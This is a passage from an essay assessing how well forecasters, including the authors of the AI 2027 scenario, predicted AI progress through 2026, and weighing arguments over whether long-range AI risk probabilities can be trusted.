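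The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have said that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Another is what share of people in rich countries will be in the labour force. That question is more closely related to society after AGI than any settled so far.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

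Because a scenario's many predictions depend on one another, the natural way to score it is to measure how far the world has moved along its path. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario this way for the events of 2025, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast.

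OpenAI's valuation, for example, reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six and a half months after the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company was worth that much in June, after about three months. Dividing three by six and a half gives a pace of 0.46 times the scenario's. Lifland later put the authors' own figure at 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

The main result was that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the authors used this figure to stretch the rest of their timetable. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, those events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the authors also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates moved to between mid-2028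 and mid-2030.

The calculation assumes that the scenario's events will happen and that only their timing is wrong. A pace multiplier can't show that the world is on a different path, because it treats every missed prediction as a delay.

The 65% also depends on how one groups the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to combine the results within each category first, which gives between 58% and 66%, because they think computing power is a weaker sign of how close AGI is than AI's abilities are. Their choice seems right, because if the seven predictions about computing power had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

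The choice of baseline matters just as much, because the same measurements can put AI well behind schedule or slightly ahead of it. Time horizons, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph on the scenario's website, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the scenario's underlying model.

"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, had the worst result, with a pace multiplier of only 17%. The Second Thoughts post called it the most important part of the forecast, since the later story depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure looked worse than it was because, after publishing, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Uplift had grown at about the rate they expected, but from that lower start it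 had only just reached the scenario's initial level by the end of the year.

Their reply explains the low number, but it also means they misjudged the present, which is usually easier to get right than the future. Nobody can observe uplift directly. A controlled trial by METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down, while staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that the tools doubled their coding speed.

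The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were hard to get wrong, and the authors admit that their description of how companies train AI was already true when they wrote it. They marked themselves down for predicting that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, because they later estimated the lead at zero to two months. A reader asked which company they thought was leading, since different companies were now ahead at different things.

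### Later grades and outside ones

Forecasters can be lenient when they grade themselves, so scores from other people are useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated that the world was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six months, a pace of about 0.8, which is more favorable than the scenario authors' own grade. But the paper covered only the first few months, whose predictions it describes as the easiest to verify.

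In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from grading different predictions. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the scenario's worst misses. The scenario had expected AI's score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached 74.5%. The update also dropped the predictions about computing power in late 2025, most of which had done well, so the net effect is unclear.

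By then, the forecasters' biggest numerical error was about politics. They had expected many more Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the survey they had chosen showed no increase. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also concedes that the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, had not come true.

Three months later, the result for uplift reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that a 1.7-times speedup put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect that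 AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

The scenario got this right, but the model that its authors had built to improve on it did not. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration by November. The new estimate, which turned the scenario's weakest prediction into one of its best, is also fragile. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the estimate.

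### What both camps got wrong

The joint Asterisk article on the two rival scenarios made a different kind of prediction, one that both sides accepted although they disagreed about nearly everything that would happen later. It predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs, and that AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

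In mathematics, the forecast about discovery failed within a year. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. In September, AI also appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years.

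A defender of the article could say that "science" means finding things out about the physical world, or that AI isn't independent as long as people choose its problems. The article gave no rules for settling the question, so neither reply is absurd. But human scientists often work on problems someone else chose, and few people would deny that a mathematician who solved an important open problem had discovered something. The forecast may still hold for laboratory science.

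Other parts of the article have held up better. AI has not yet had large effects on employment. The article also predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* side may no longer believe this. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Agreement between opponents is good evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, they are right with probability

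0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%.

If forecasters rely on the same information and always make the same errors, their agreement leaves the probability at 70%. The two camps had read the same papers and watched the same AI systems, and neither had seen AI do original mathematics at this level. Writing the article jointly didn't help either, because it favoured statements that nobody objected to strongly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accepted the forecast for 2029 "only barely", which the agreement alone would not have shown.

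### The wider record

Many other people were surprised as well. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
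| Most forecasters: AI can do three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: no large effects on economic output or employment yet | Correct |

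Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but his judgement is only partly independent because he relies on its authors' own estimate of 70% to 90%.

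His conclusion doesn't fit one group of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 survey respondents. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted a score of 1.1 on a test of AI research skills, and the best AI scored 1.13. People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later, which resembles the tournament's finding. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so it isn't fully independent of the scenario either.

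These forecasters did much worse on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks. They expected the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated public concern. Scenarios of society after AGI are mostly about how people, companies and governments respond, so a good record on benchmarks is less relevant to them than a good record on AI's effects.

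The AI company leaders' predictions about the speed of progress were close, perhaps because they could see unreleased systems. That knowledge gives them no obvious advantage in predicting whether voters will keep their influence once those systems do most of the work, and their companies profit if people believe voters will.

### The case against long-range probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that for some outcomes, no track record could be good enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

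A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But the industrial revolution and the extinction of other animals provide almost no evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technology and government. That leaves personal judgement, which a sceptic has reason to trust only if the forecaster has been right before about similar things.

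Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long forecasting record can't show whether somebody exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, and so can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. With Brier scores, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring better.

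The figure of a trillion assumes that F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get easier questions by luck. If they forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out. When the true probability p is below 1%, G's Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)² on average. By an original calculation, about a thousand events of this kind would then be enough, or about 100,000 events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because nobody has a thousand settled questions about events that are both this rare and similar to an AI catastrophe.

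They also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They recommend that readers who must trust someone's estimates choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts'. The tournament's results have since weakened the case for that advice. Superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall, and they were less accurate on the AI questions.

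Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about government. They say a state that restricts what people may do with AI owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a risk estimate based on intuition doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they accept forecasts of milestones such as changes in the labour market, where a record of success does count. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

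Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied on the forecasters' behalf in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. She also values watching estimates change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions in both directions.

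The Ukraine example shows that forecasts of an unusual event can be useful, but there have been many invasions and no AI takeovers. Another of her examples unintentionally makes her case better. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped hackers shut down the American power grid for a day. If this person gives such an attack a 1% chance, their estimate today should be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what they said. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had only called the risk negligible.

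Hickman also argues that people who keep being surprised by AI's progress deserve less trust when they dismiss it as hype. That is reasonable when they are dismissing claims about speed, which they have misjudged. Their record is a much weaker reason to distrust their views on extinction, and the tournament found no link between those views and how accurately people predicted AI's progress.

Some of the tournament's organisers had conceded part of the sceptics' case before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say the subject has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask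 experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to some parts of the example claim more than others. Mara gives the claim a 60% probability, so the difficulty of measuring tiny risks doesn't arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can learn to forecast milestones like the claim's first part, that AI comes to do almost all paid work more cheaply than people. But the step from there to citizens losing their influence has no close precedents or accepted theory. Even if Mara forecast wages perfectly until 2035, that would give Tom little reason to accept this step.
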